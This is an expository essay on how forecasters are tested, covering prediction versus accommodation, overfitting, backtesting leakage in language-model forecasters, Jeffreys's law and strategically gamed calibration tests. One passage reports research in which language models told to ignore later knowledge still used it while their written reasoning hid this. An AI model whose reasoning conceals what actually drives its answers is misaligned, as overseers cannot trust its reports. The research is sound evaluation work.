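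John Maynard Keynes took Mill's side in 1921 and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He pointed out that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and this reason adds to the support the data provide. Keynes thought that a hypothesis that was just a guess gains nothing from being proposed before the data were seen.

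Data can support a theory that was built to fit them, although some philosophers have held that they give it no support at all. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. If we then propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, the data support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them. The philosopher Colin Howson argued this with a similar example. Dellsén adds that if such data gave no support, a scientist who revised a successful theory to cover one more result would lose all the support that the old version had.

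Other kinds of fitting deserve more suspicion. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks whether a hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false. The urn hypothesis would probably have failed. But Mayo also discusses a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so the study was a weak test of any correlation it found.

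Patrick Maher's coin-toss example makes the best case for prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in $6 \times 10^{29}$, so it is much more likely that this person has a reliable method.

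Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people expect the pattern to continue. We then trust them about equally, because anyone can see the pattern and we learn little from the early forecast that we couldn't learn from the tosses. Many philosophers accept the moderate position that a successful prediction counts for more when it is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method. This position fits both cases, and it also helps explain why we would object to a scientist who claimed to have predicted a result that she already knew. *State of the field*, a survey of the dispute, discusses the scientist's case.

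### Prediction as evidence against overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, gave a more statistical account of what that other merit might be. Real data contain accidents, such as measurement errors, and a sufficiently flexible theory can fit both the pattern and the accidents. It then *overfits*, and it forecasts new data less accurately because the accidents won't recur.

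In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of some data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers to fit all the data. If we can examine both theories and measure how well each balances fit against simplicity, it doesn't matter how much of the data each theorist had seen. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober measure the balance with a criterion developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts one for each adjustable number in the model.

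Critics have questioned the inference from Penny's success to how she built her theory. Dellsén replies instead that accommodation has its own advantage. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to fake the data if they contradict the prediction. A scientist who designs a theory around existing data has less reason to, because they can change the theory instead. Dellsén accepts that prediction can also have advantages, and thinks science benefits from having some scientists who predict and others who accommodate.

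Hitchcock and Sober's account also explains why timing matters more for some theories than for others. We can see how flexible a theory is when it is a straight line through a few points. Neural networks are harder to judge because some fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects this discovery with the dispute about prediction. Because we can't tell whether a network has overfitted just by counting its parameters, we have more reason to ask for forecasts.

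### What it costs to learn from the data

Dawid's prequential method deals with overfitting without examining how the theorist worked. The forecaster may use each observation to improve later forecasts, but only after forecasting it. Dawid calls this rule "no peeping" in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, and concludes that the total loss automatically penalizes models that are too flexible or too rigid.

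Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. One forecaster says 50% every time, and its total logarithmic loss is $100 \ln 2$, or 69.3 nats. Another uses Laplace's rule, starting with no idea of the coin's bias and learning as it goes. If we let it see all the tosses first and choose the bias that fits them best, it also chooses 50% and gets 69.3. But if it has to forecast each toss in turn, its total loss is

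$$\ln\left[101\binom{100}{50}\right] \approx 71.4.$$

The forecaster loses the extra 2.1 nats or so because it has to learn the bias. Much of this loss comes early. If five of the first ten tosses are heads, the forecaster has already lost 1.0 of the 2.1 nats. Learning is worth the loss if there is something to learn, as when Alice beat her rival on a box that showed white in 30 of 100 rounds.

The price grows slowly. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, it is still only 4.4 nats. More generally, a forecaster that has to learn $k$ adjustable numbers from $n$ observations loses about

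$$\frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

nats compared with one that used the best values from the start, plus an amount that doesn't grow with $n$. This holds for well-behaved models when the observations come from the model. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proved in the 1980s that, for almost all values of the adjustable numbers, no method of forecasting can do appreciably better on average. Rissanen was studying data compression, where the same total is the length of a code for the data. In those terms, a message that reports the 100 tosses takes 100 bits if both sides assume a fair coin and 103 if they use Laplace's rule. Rissanen called this the *predictive description length*, and recommended choosing the model that makes it shortest.

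Statisticians more often guard against overfitting with *cross-validation*. In the simplest version, they leave out one observation, fit the model to the others, forecast the missing one, and repeat for every observation. For each head in the example, the other 99 tosses contain 49 heads, so Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability 50/101. Each tail likewise gets a probability of 50/101, so the total loss is 70.3 nats. Cross-validation therefore adds a penalty of about one nat for the unknown bias, as Akaike's criterion does, and this penalty stays about the same however many tosses there are.

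Dawid objects that cross-validation removes only part of the problem. It never uses a toss to forecast itself, but it uses the first toss to forecast the second and the second to forecast the first. *Prequential Analysis* calls the resulting over-optimism indirect "substitution bias". Successive forecasts avoid this bias because each one uses only earlier observations.

The methods can lead to different choices. Suppose the coin is fair, so nobody can improve on 50%, and a tester picks whichever of the two forecasters has the lower loss. The tester will sometimes pick the one that learns the bias, because the tosses happened to come out uneven.

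| How the tester scores the forecaster that learns | Wrong choices, 100 tosses | Wrong choices, 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to all the tosses | 92% | 99% |
| Leaving out one toss at a time | 13% | 16% |
| Successive forecasts | 4% | 0.3% |

Successive forecasts have a drawback too, because a forecaster's total loss always includes its early mistakes. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, Laplace's rule gives better forecasts than a constant 50%, on average, after about 100 tosses. But its total loss doesn't become lower, on average, until about 470 tosses. Between those points, a tester who compares total losses will tend to choose the forecaster that is now worse. Someone choosing a forecaster for future tosses should therefore look at the recent forecasts separately.

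### Testing language models on past events

A tester can easily withhold a toss from Laplace's rule until the rule has forecast it. This is much harder with a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text that may include news of the event in question. Researchers could ask only about the future, but then they might wait months or years for the answers. They often *backtest* instead, by asking the model to forecast, as if from some past date, events that have since happened. The outcomes may already be in the model's training text. A tester can't examine everything the model has learned, so this is the sort of case in which Hitchcock and Sober would want to know whether the forecast came before the outcome.

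Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 backtest uses only questions that have been settled, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy for this sort of reason.

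When researchers write questions from news reports after the event, the wording can reveal the answer. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask this unless one had been found there. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no news. On later questions with four possible answers, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

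Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers ask the search engine for pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checks how well this works on about 390 forecasting questions.

| Search engine | Questions with a major leak | Questions with a page that revealed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 41% |
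| DuckDuckGo | 81% | 55% |

Some of the pages were old but had been updated. A search for pages from before November 2021 about North Korean missiles returned a list, first published in 2017, that included launches up to 2023. Other old articles had recent headlines beside them. When El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model only clean pages, its average Brier loss was 0.242, about the same as without any search. With pages that contained strong leaks, it was 0.108. The comparison exaggerates the usual effect, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer.

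Removing pages that leak later information doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an old page can rank highly in search results as a result of what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some testers give a filter the answer to each question so that it can remove pages that reveal it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that what the forecaster sees may then depend on the outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection, including date limits and a second model that looks for leaks, but warns that a date-limited search may still return revised statistics instead of the original figures.

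### Measuring the leak

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work reliably. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without this instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so a tester reading it would have seen little sign of the problem.

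But it isn't clear how much of such a gap comes from leaked answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out that models also legitimately know more about the period just before their training data ended, and that this knowledge becomes outdated. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after that date, so no answer could have leaked. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier loss relative to human forecasts. Zhang and Stadie also proved that no one can separate leakage from this effect using only a backtest's forecasts and outcomes, however many questions it includes.

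Li and colleagues have some better evidence. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a loss of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had a loss of 0.204, although the two did about equally well on later questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to January 2025, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. Leaked answers probably explain part of the gap, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge.

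Zhang and Stadie measured leakage directly by adding invented news reports about real forecasting questions to a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens, or pieces of words, except that the reports stated the outcomes for only one copy. A single report of the outcome reduced the loss by about 0.01, sixteen reports by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. The two copies did about equally well on questions without any planted reports.

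Even a faint memory can make a large difference. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a 30% chance, and the event happens. The Brier loss is 0.49. If a partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, the loss falls to about 0.12. In general, if leakage moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome, it removes a share

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

of the loss, which is 75% when $w$ is one half. The gain is largest for surprising outcomes, because the honest loss there is large. With sixty-four reports, leakage reduced the loss by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. So leakage can make a model look good at foreseeing surprises, which is what people most want from a forecaster.

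Zhang and Stadie think researchers can still use backtests. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get later, but leaked answers stop where the training data ends, so a sudden jump in the loss at that point suggests leakage. They found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. The jump only roughly measures the damage, and in the experiment with planted leaks it was about twice the true average. They also used a different method to compare five models that had suspicious gaps with a similar model whose training data ended earlier. They found no significant leakage, though the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

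Another solution is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of such models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports others with up to 4 billion parameters, which perform almost as well as ordinary models of about that size on tests of common sense and reading. These models are useful for studying past financial markets, but they are far weaker than the leading models, so we can learn little from their forecasts about how well the leading models would have done.

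### Questions about the real future

The answers to live questions can't leak because nobody knows them yet, and the tester can't choose questions by how they turned out. But testers have to wait for the outcomes, and systems tested at different times have to answer different questions. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four search services returned every two days for 150 open questions, so that they could later test every model on the same questions with the same evidence. This prevents leaks through searching, but a model trained after the questions closed may still have learned the answers in training.

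Live questions also don't show where a good forecast came from. Many of them come from prediction markets, and a system that finds the market price can match human forecasters by copying it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much each one improves on that price. Live questions can cover a narrow range of topics, too. Of the 6,402 questions they counted in ForecastBench, a leading live test, about half came from one database of armed conflicts, and most of those were about whether some kind of violence would increase in a certain country.

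A more basic problem is that many outcomes may depend on one event, such as an election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every coin in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Forecasters must submit all their forecasts before seeing any results. An honest forecaster says 50% for each coin and has a log loss of 0.69 nats per toss, whatever the hidden toss was. A gambler who says two-thirds has an average loss of 0.64 if the guess about the hidden toss is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. The gambler does worse on average over the two possibilities, but if other gamblers bet the opposite way, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long test. Adding questions from the same period doesn't fix this, because they all depend on the same hidden toss. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing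 forecasters over several separate periods, with a new starting date for each.

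## Whether forecasters who pass every test must agree

If one weather service forecasts a 50% chance of rain on thousands of days when another forecasts 60%, at most one of them can be calibrated on those days, because the share of wet days can't be both 50% and 60%. So if both services keep passing every test, including tests on the days when they differ, their forecasts should eventually agree. Dawid called this *Jeffreys's law* in 1984, after the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. Jeffreys wrote in 1938 that once a law has passed enough checks, its next prediction becomes almost certain, "whether the law is true or not". Dawid admitted that his own law was a distorted reading of Jeffreys.

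If there is a data-generating process, a forecaster who used its probabilities would pass almost any fair test. By Jeffreys's law, anyone else who passed the same tests would have to agree with that forecaster, and so would have the right probabilities without having been given them. Mathematicians have proved several versions of the law, and the assumptions behind each one matter.

### People who start with different opinions

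The idea that forecasters who share evidence come to agree goes back at least to de Finetti in 1937 (Vovk 2007, *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*). David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962. They considered two people who each assign a probability to every possible sequence of observations, see the same observations, and update their probabilities in the standard Bayesian way. The theorem requires that the second person never give probability zero to anything the first considers possible.

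Write $Q_n$ and $P_n$ for the first and second person's probabilities for the future after $n$ observations. Under the first person's own probabilities, it is then certain that

$$\max_E \left|P_n(E)-Q_n(E)\right| \to 0,$$

where $E$ can be any event in the future, however distant. (Strictly, the maximum is a least upper bound.)

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with two people, here called Grace and Henry, who watch the same coin. At first, Grace gives heads an 11% chance and Henry gives it 89%. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Grace's forecast is $(k+1)/(n+9)$ and Henry's is $(k+8)/(n+9)$. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, 600 tosses gave 386 heads. Grace then gives heads a 63.5% chance on the next toss and Henry gives it 64.7%, so they nearly agree. But they still disagree noticeably about the distant future. Grace gives about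 a 38% chance that the long-run share of heads will be above 64.1%, and Henry gives about 62%.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one person gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. After those 600 tosses, Henry's probability for the actual sequence was about 59 times Grace's, and the ratio approaches 76 as the tosses continue. Under the theorem's assumptions, the first person is certain that the ratio will converge to a finite value above zero. That can happen only if the two people's forecasts also converge, because serious disagreement about the future would keep changing the ratio.

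The requirement about zero probabilities is strong. If Grace were certain that the coin's chance of heads was 30%, and Henry were certain it was 75%, neither would learn from the tosses and they would disagree forever. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that the requirement is essentially necessary. Even a small violation can stop the theorem from applying. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, gives the example of two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. One forecaster gives the first event a one-in-a-million chance and the second no chance, and the other does the reverse.

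It also doesn't show that Grace's and Henry's forecasts will come to match the coin's true probabilities. Grace's forecast for the next toss approaches the correct 65%. But because she initially spread her belief smoothly over all possible biases, she always gives probability zero to a long-run share of *exactly* 65%, which is certain to occur. By the theorem's measure, her forecast of the whole future therefore stays as far as possible from the truth, even as it approaches Henry's. Her forecasts for the next ten or the next thousand tosses still become accurate.

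A more serious limitation, which Vovk points out, is that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, read in the Bayesian way, shows only what a Bayesian must believe will happen. Dawid's theorem on calibration has the same limitation, since a coherent forecaster may be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong.

### Calibration on every set of days a program could choose

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, assumed nothing about what the forecasters believe, only that they pass. Each forecaster is a computer program that takes the outcomes so far and calculates the probability of rain tomorrow. The tester selects days using any rule that a program could follow, such as "days after two wet days", and checks calibration on each selection that never runs out. If two forecasters with forecasts $p_i$ and $q_i$ pass all of these tests on the same sequence of outcomes, then

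$$p_i - q_i \to 0.$$

The reason is the same as for the two weather services. Suppose the tester selects every day on which the first forecast is at least five percentage points above the second. A program can make this selection, because programs produced both forecasts. If there were infinitely many such days, the two average forecasts would always be at least five points apart, and the share of wet days couldn't approach both. Since both forecasters pass every test, there can be only finitely many such days. The same argument works for a gap of one point or a tenth of a point, and when the second forecast is the higher one.

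The tester can't use every imaginable rule, because for any sequence of weather some list of dates happens to contain only the wet days, and a tester with that list could fail almost anyone. If the rules are limited to those a program could follow, there are few enough that a forecaster with the right probabilities is certain to pass them all. Dawid wanted a very broad set of tests that was still small enough for such a forecaster to pass every one, and he told Vovk and Shafer that he wasn't particularly interested in computability as such.

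Forecasters who pass every test must agree in the long run, and Dawid suggested treating the probabilities they agree on as objective probabilities for the sequence. This is consistent with his doubt that there is a data-generating process, because these probabilities are defined by forecasts and outcomes alone. He notes that no program can find them for every sequence, and that they may not exist for some sequences, because no forecasting program passes all the tests.

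### Betting against two forecasters at once

Both theorems concern infinite sequences, but a version based on the betting test works for finite ones. Suppose that one forecaster says 50% every day and another says 60%. A gambler opens two accounts with £1 in each, one for betting against each forecaster, and bets in both as if the chance of rain were about 55.05%. This number is a geometric mean of the two forecasts. The gambler calculates

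$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.6}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.4}=0.54772+0.44721=0.99494$$

and divides each term by the total, so that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to one. Each day's bet multiplies the money in the accounts as follows.

| Weather | Account against 50% | Account against 60% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | × 1.101 | × 0.918 | × 1.010 |
| Dry | × 0.899 | × 1.124 | × 1.010 |

Each day one account gains and the other loses, but their geometric mean grows by a factor of 1/0.99494, or about half a percent, whatever the weather. The mean reaches £100 after about 907 days, so at least one account must then hold £100 or more. If the forecaster that account bets against had the right probabilities, the chance of the account ever reaching £100 would be at most 1%.

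The gambler doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster is wrong, because the weather decides which account grows.

| Share of 907 days that are wet | Account against 50% | Account against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1p | about £1 million |
| 55% | about £94 | about £106 |
| 60% | about £920,000 | about 1p |

A forecaster can also survive these bets and be badly wrong. If it rains on only 30% of the days, the 60% and 50% forecasts are both too high. But the gambler, who bets as if the chance of rain is 55%, bets against rain with the 60% forecaster and gets rich, then bets on rain with the 50% forecaster and loses nearly everything.

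Other pairs of forecasts obey a similar rule, even if they change every day. Let $K_n$ and $L_n$ be the amounts in the two accounts after $n$ days. For yes-or-no outcomes, a bound that Vovk gives becomes

$$\ln K_n+\ln L_n \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2.$$

If neither account ever reaches £20, the squared differences between the forecasts add up to less than $2\ln 20$, which is about 5.99. So the forecasters can differ by ten percentage points or more on at most 599 days, however long the test lasts.

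Suppose one of the forecasters uses the true probabilities. The gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20 against that forecaster. If the gambler doesn't reach £20 against either forecaster, the bound implies that the other forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error over 10,000 days is less than 2.5 percentage points.

The gambler, however, needs the true probabilities to place these bets. A tester with only two ordinary weather services can learn that they disagree and that at least one is wrong. But if both make the same mistake, the geometric mean will contain it too. For example, two services that both used Laplace's rule on alternating weather would agree and be equally bad. To rule out every such mistake, a tester would need an enormous variety of rivals or betting strategies, as in Dawid's version, and nobody can try them all.

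Small disagreements can also take a very long time to matter. Suppose one forecaster always says 50% and another adds 40 percentage points divided by the square root of the day number. The second says 90% on the first day, 54% on the hundredth and 50.4% on the ten-thousandth. The squared differences add up to infinity, so the gambler eventually becomes as rich as they like against at least one of them. But the bound doesn't guarantee £20 in either account until about ten quadrillion days have passed. If the second forecaster instead divides by the day number itself, the squared differences add up to only about 0.26. Vovk proved that when two forecasters are this close, a gambler who can become infinitely rich against one can also do so against the other.

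Scoring rules give a related result. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 55% loses 0.0025 less than the average of the losses for 50% and 60%, whatever the outcome. After 1,000 days, at least one of the original forecasters is therefore 2.5 points or more behind someone who said 55% every day. The midpoint has no such advantage under absolute error, because for a yes-or-no outcome its error is exactly the average of the other two. In *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, Dawid and Vovk (2009) obtained the strongest of their three kinds of result for the logarithmic and squared losses, but only the weakest for the absolute loss.

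### Forecasts of the whole future

Forecasts for tomorrow are the easiest to test, because the gambler can settle each bet before placing the next. Vovk extended the betting approach to forecasters who each day give probabilities for the entire future. For any short run of weather, such as wet, wet, dry, the gambler can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coming days match it. The price in pounds is the forecaster's probability for that run. The next day, the gambler can sell the ticket at the forecaster's new price or keep it.

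Vovk proved that the gambler has a strategy that guarantees at least one of three results:

1. The two forecasts of the whole future converge, in the same strong sense as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.
2. The gambler's capital against the first forecaster grows without limit.
3. The gambler's capital against the second forecaster grows without limit.

This holds for every sequence of weather, whatever produces it. The forecasters can start with any opinions, and their forecasts on different days don't have to be consistent with each other.

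The strategy is a longer version of the bet on 55.05%. Whenever the two forecasts differ by more than some fixed amount, the gambler looks for a number of days over which the difference shows up, bets towards the geometric mean of the two forecasts for those days, and waits for them to pass. Each bet multiplies the geometric mean of the two accounts by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. If the forecasts kept differing by this much, the gambler could repeat the bet forever, and at least one account would grow without limit. To catch smaller differences, the gambler sets aside part of the starting money for each of a series of smaller thresholds.

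The wait can be very long, though. Two astronomers might agree in their forecasts for every night of the next 2,500 years and then disagree about whether a certain comet will return. The gambler can't collect on that bet any sooner unless one of the astronomers changes their mind. The inequality for next-day forecasts gives a definite bound, but Vovk knows of no long-range version of the law that does. The long-range version has the widest conclusion but is the least useful to a tester, so someone who wants results within a lifetime has to settle for agreement about the near future.

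Vovk relates his theorem to two philosophical accounts of truth. One defines truth as agreement with reality. The other, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held, defines it as the point at which opinions converge. In Vovk's game, forecasters who keep agreeing with reality must converge. But convergence doesn't guarantee agreement with reality, because two forecasters can agree with each other from the first day and both lose all their money.

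### When nobody learns the outcomes

In the original game, the gambler can discredit a forecaster only if outcomes become known. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not the Jeffreys of Jeffreys's law) argued that evidence need never be certain, and Vovk adapted the game to allow for this. In his version, tickets may never pay out, so the gambler can profit only when a forecaster changes a price.

In Vovk's counterexample, two historians give probabilities that it rained in a certain town on each day of a year for which no records survive. One says 20% for every day and the other says 60%, and neither ever changes a number. A gambler who buys a ticket for 20p can only sell it again for 20p. The gambler's account against each historian therefore stays at £1, so neither historian fails the test, even though they never agree.

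Vovk had to assume some agreement between the forecasters to recover the rest. If they come to agree about every fixed, finite set of outcomes, and the gambler doesn't become infinitely rich against either, then they also come to agree about the whole sequence. But this doesn't resolve Alice and Bob's disagreement about whether the sealed box contains a coin or an urn. If nobody ever opens the box, bets on its contents can't be settled, just like bets on the lost year's weather.

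### What successful forecasters can still disagree about

Forecasters with different information may both pass and never agree. For example, forecaster A might always say 30%, while forecaster B uses a barometer. If the barometer readings follow no pattern and the tester selects days only by past weather, both can pass forever. But A fails once the tester selects the days on which B says 60%. Dawid accepts that his objective probabilities depend on the available information, so people with barometers have a different set from people without them.

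The law also applies only to the history that occurred. Two services might agree about ordinary weather but disagree completely about what follows a day of 50 °C in London. Until such a day comes, no test of their next-day forecasts can detect the difference. Comparing their forecasts of the whole future hardly helps, because if both give such a day a one-in-a-million chance of ever happening, the disagreement can make their probabilities for any future event differ by at most one in a million.

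Agreement so far doesn't guarantee future agreement either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the word "grue", which describes things that are green if somebody first examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. The theories that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue yield the same forecasts until that date. Dawid thinks his approach solves Goodman's riddle, or at least avoids it, because testing will eventually distinguish the theories. But testing can distinguish them only after the date has passed, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose between them before then.

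Dawid also cites the law to support his view that nobody needs to distinguish theories that no evidence could tell apart, such as the two theories about aspirin. But the theorems prove only that successful forecasts converge, not that the remaining differences are unimportant. For example, Erin and Frank agreed on every storm forecast but still disagreed about whether to pay for a clamp.

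## Whether a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Forecasters who pass every test must end up agreeing, but no tester can run every test. A real tester uses a few, and the forecaster often knows which ones. Brier worried that forecasters might study the scoring system instead of the weather. Mathematicians have since developed a branch of their field to study this problem, which Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls "strategic hypothesis testing". A strategic forecaster knows the test but nothing about the data-generating process, and chooses forecasts in order to pass.

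### Weather that contradicts every forecast

In 1985 Dawid gave an example that seems to leave such a forecaster no chance. Imagine that it rains on exactly those days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%:

$$x_n = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_n < 1/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every day with a forecast below 50% is wet and every other day is dry, so each forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Vovk and Shafer (2005) point out in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* that a gambler could double their money against these forecasts every day. They trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

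This weather follows a simple rule, so a second program could predict it perfectly by working out the original forecaster's predictions. But other weather could contradict the second program in the same way. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) uses chance instead of a fixed rule. In its example, the true chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecast is 30%, and 30% whenever the forecast is 70%, and every other forecast is wrong too. Dawid concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" (quoted in Sterkenburg, 2017).

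### Choosing at random between two forecasts

Dawid's example works only if the weather can respond to the forecast, which real rain doesn't do. A forecaster can guard against even weather that responds by tossing a coin at the last moment to choose the forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who says 30% or 60% with equal probability. If the weather is fixed before the coin lands, nothing can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

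*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can choose weather that keeps the forecaster's probabilities from matching the observed frequencies. A forecaster that can randomise can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to those frequencies on every possible sequence of weather, even if it knows nothing about the weather.

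A simple method of this kind uses ten ranges (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). Each morning the forecaster looks at its own record and does the following.

1. If there is a range it has never used, or one where the share of wet days has so far fallen inside the range, it forecasts that range.
2. Otherwise, every range has been too low or too high. The bottom range can't have been too high, because the share of wet days can't be negative, so it has been too low. For the same reason, the top range has been too high. Somewhere on the scale, therefore, a range that has been too low lies just below one that has been too high.
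3. The forecaster picks one of these two neighbours at random, with odds that make their errors cancel.

For example, suppose the neighbours are 30–40% and 40–50%, which meet at 40%. The days with the lower forecast include 3 more wet days than 40% of them would be, and the days with the higher forecast include 2 fewer. The forecaster picks the lower range with probability 2/5 and the higher one with probability 3/5. Whatever the weather $x$, the sum of the squared errors then changes on average by

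$$2(x-0.4)\left(\tfrac25\times 3-\tfrac35\times 2\right)+(x-0.4)^2=(x-0.4)^2.$$

The bracket in the middle is zero, so neither rain nor sunshine can make the errors build up. The sum grows by less than 1 a day, so after $n$ days a range's error is typically no more than about $\sqrt n$ days. After 10,000 days that is 100 days, or 1% of the total. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) notes that several randomised methods have an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and proves that no method can do better in general.

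### Why other tests have the same weakness

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass other reasonable tests besides calibration. Any test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which the forecaster wins by passing. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could usually pass by repeating them, because a reasonable test usually passes a forecaster with the right probabilities. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise can do as well moving first in such a game as moving second. So some random way of choosing forecasts must usually pass, whatever Nature does.

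Vovk and Shafer used this argument for betting tests. If the gambler has to reveal beforehand how they would bet at each possible forecast, a forecaster who randomises can prevent them from becoming infinitely rich. The gambler can combine many betting strategies into one by dividing the starting money among them, so the forecaster can pass tests on all days, on Mondays and on days after a frost at once. Vovk and Shafer warn against overstating this result, because a gambler who spreads the money over very many strategies takes much longer to get rich.

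Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved the most general result of this kind. Each day the forecaster gives a probability for that day's outcome, and the tester applies some rule to the whole infinite record of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose that a forecaster with the right probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the data-generating process is. Then for any $\delta > 0$, however small, a strategic forecaster has a random strategy that passes with probability at least

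$$1-\varepsilon-\delta$$

on *every* sequence of outcomes. The only condition is that the rule must be a *Borel* function, which covers any rule that a tester could build up step by step from conditions on finitely many days.

The proof again treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, it could calculate the chance of rain each day, announce it, and pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover games that go on forever, but Donald Martin proved in 1998 that in a large class of infinite games, including this one, it makes no difference which player chooses a strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a single random strategy that does almost as well against everything Nature might do, including following a fixed sequence.

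The proof doesn't show how to find this strategy, and for some tests it may be very hard to compute. Shmaya also found exceptions. In one, the tester asks every day for the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days, and passes the forecaster if the answers approach 100% when that happens and 0% when it doesn't. No strategic forecaster can guarantee more than a 50% chance of passing, but nobody will ever learn who passed. Shmaya's theorem still holds for forecasts any finite number of days ahead, whether a week or a century.

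### Demanding the whole theory in advance

Testers can resist this kind of gaming by asking for more than daily forecasts. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory before the first day, including the forecasts it would make after every possible sequence of weather.

A simplified piece of their test uses only the dry spell at the start. From the theory, the tester works out the smallest number $t$ for which

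$$P(\text{the first } t \text{ days are dry, and it rains at some time after that}) \le 1\%.$$

The tester rejects the theory if the first rain comes after $t$ or more dry days, which happens with probability at most 1% if the theory is right. For a theory that gives every day a 50% chance of rain, $t$ is 7. For one that gives every day a 10% chance, it is 44, and for Laplace's rule it is 99. For a theory that it will never rain, $t$ is 0, so the tester rejects it as soon as it rains.

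A strategic forecaster can't be confident of passing on every sequence, whatever strategy it uses, because every theory has some finite $t$. If it draws a theory at random, some number of days $T$, perhaps very large, exceeds $t$ for 99% of the theories it might draw. If the first rain comes after $T$ dry days, the forecaster fails with probability at least 99%. Olszewski and Sandroni's full test works similarly for an infinite list of patterns.

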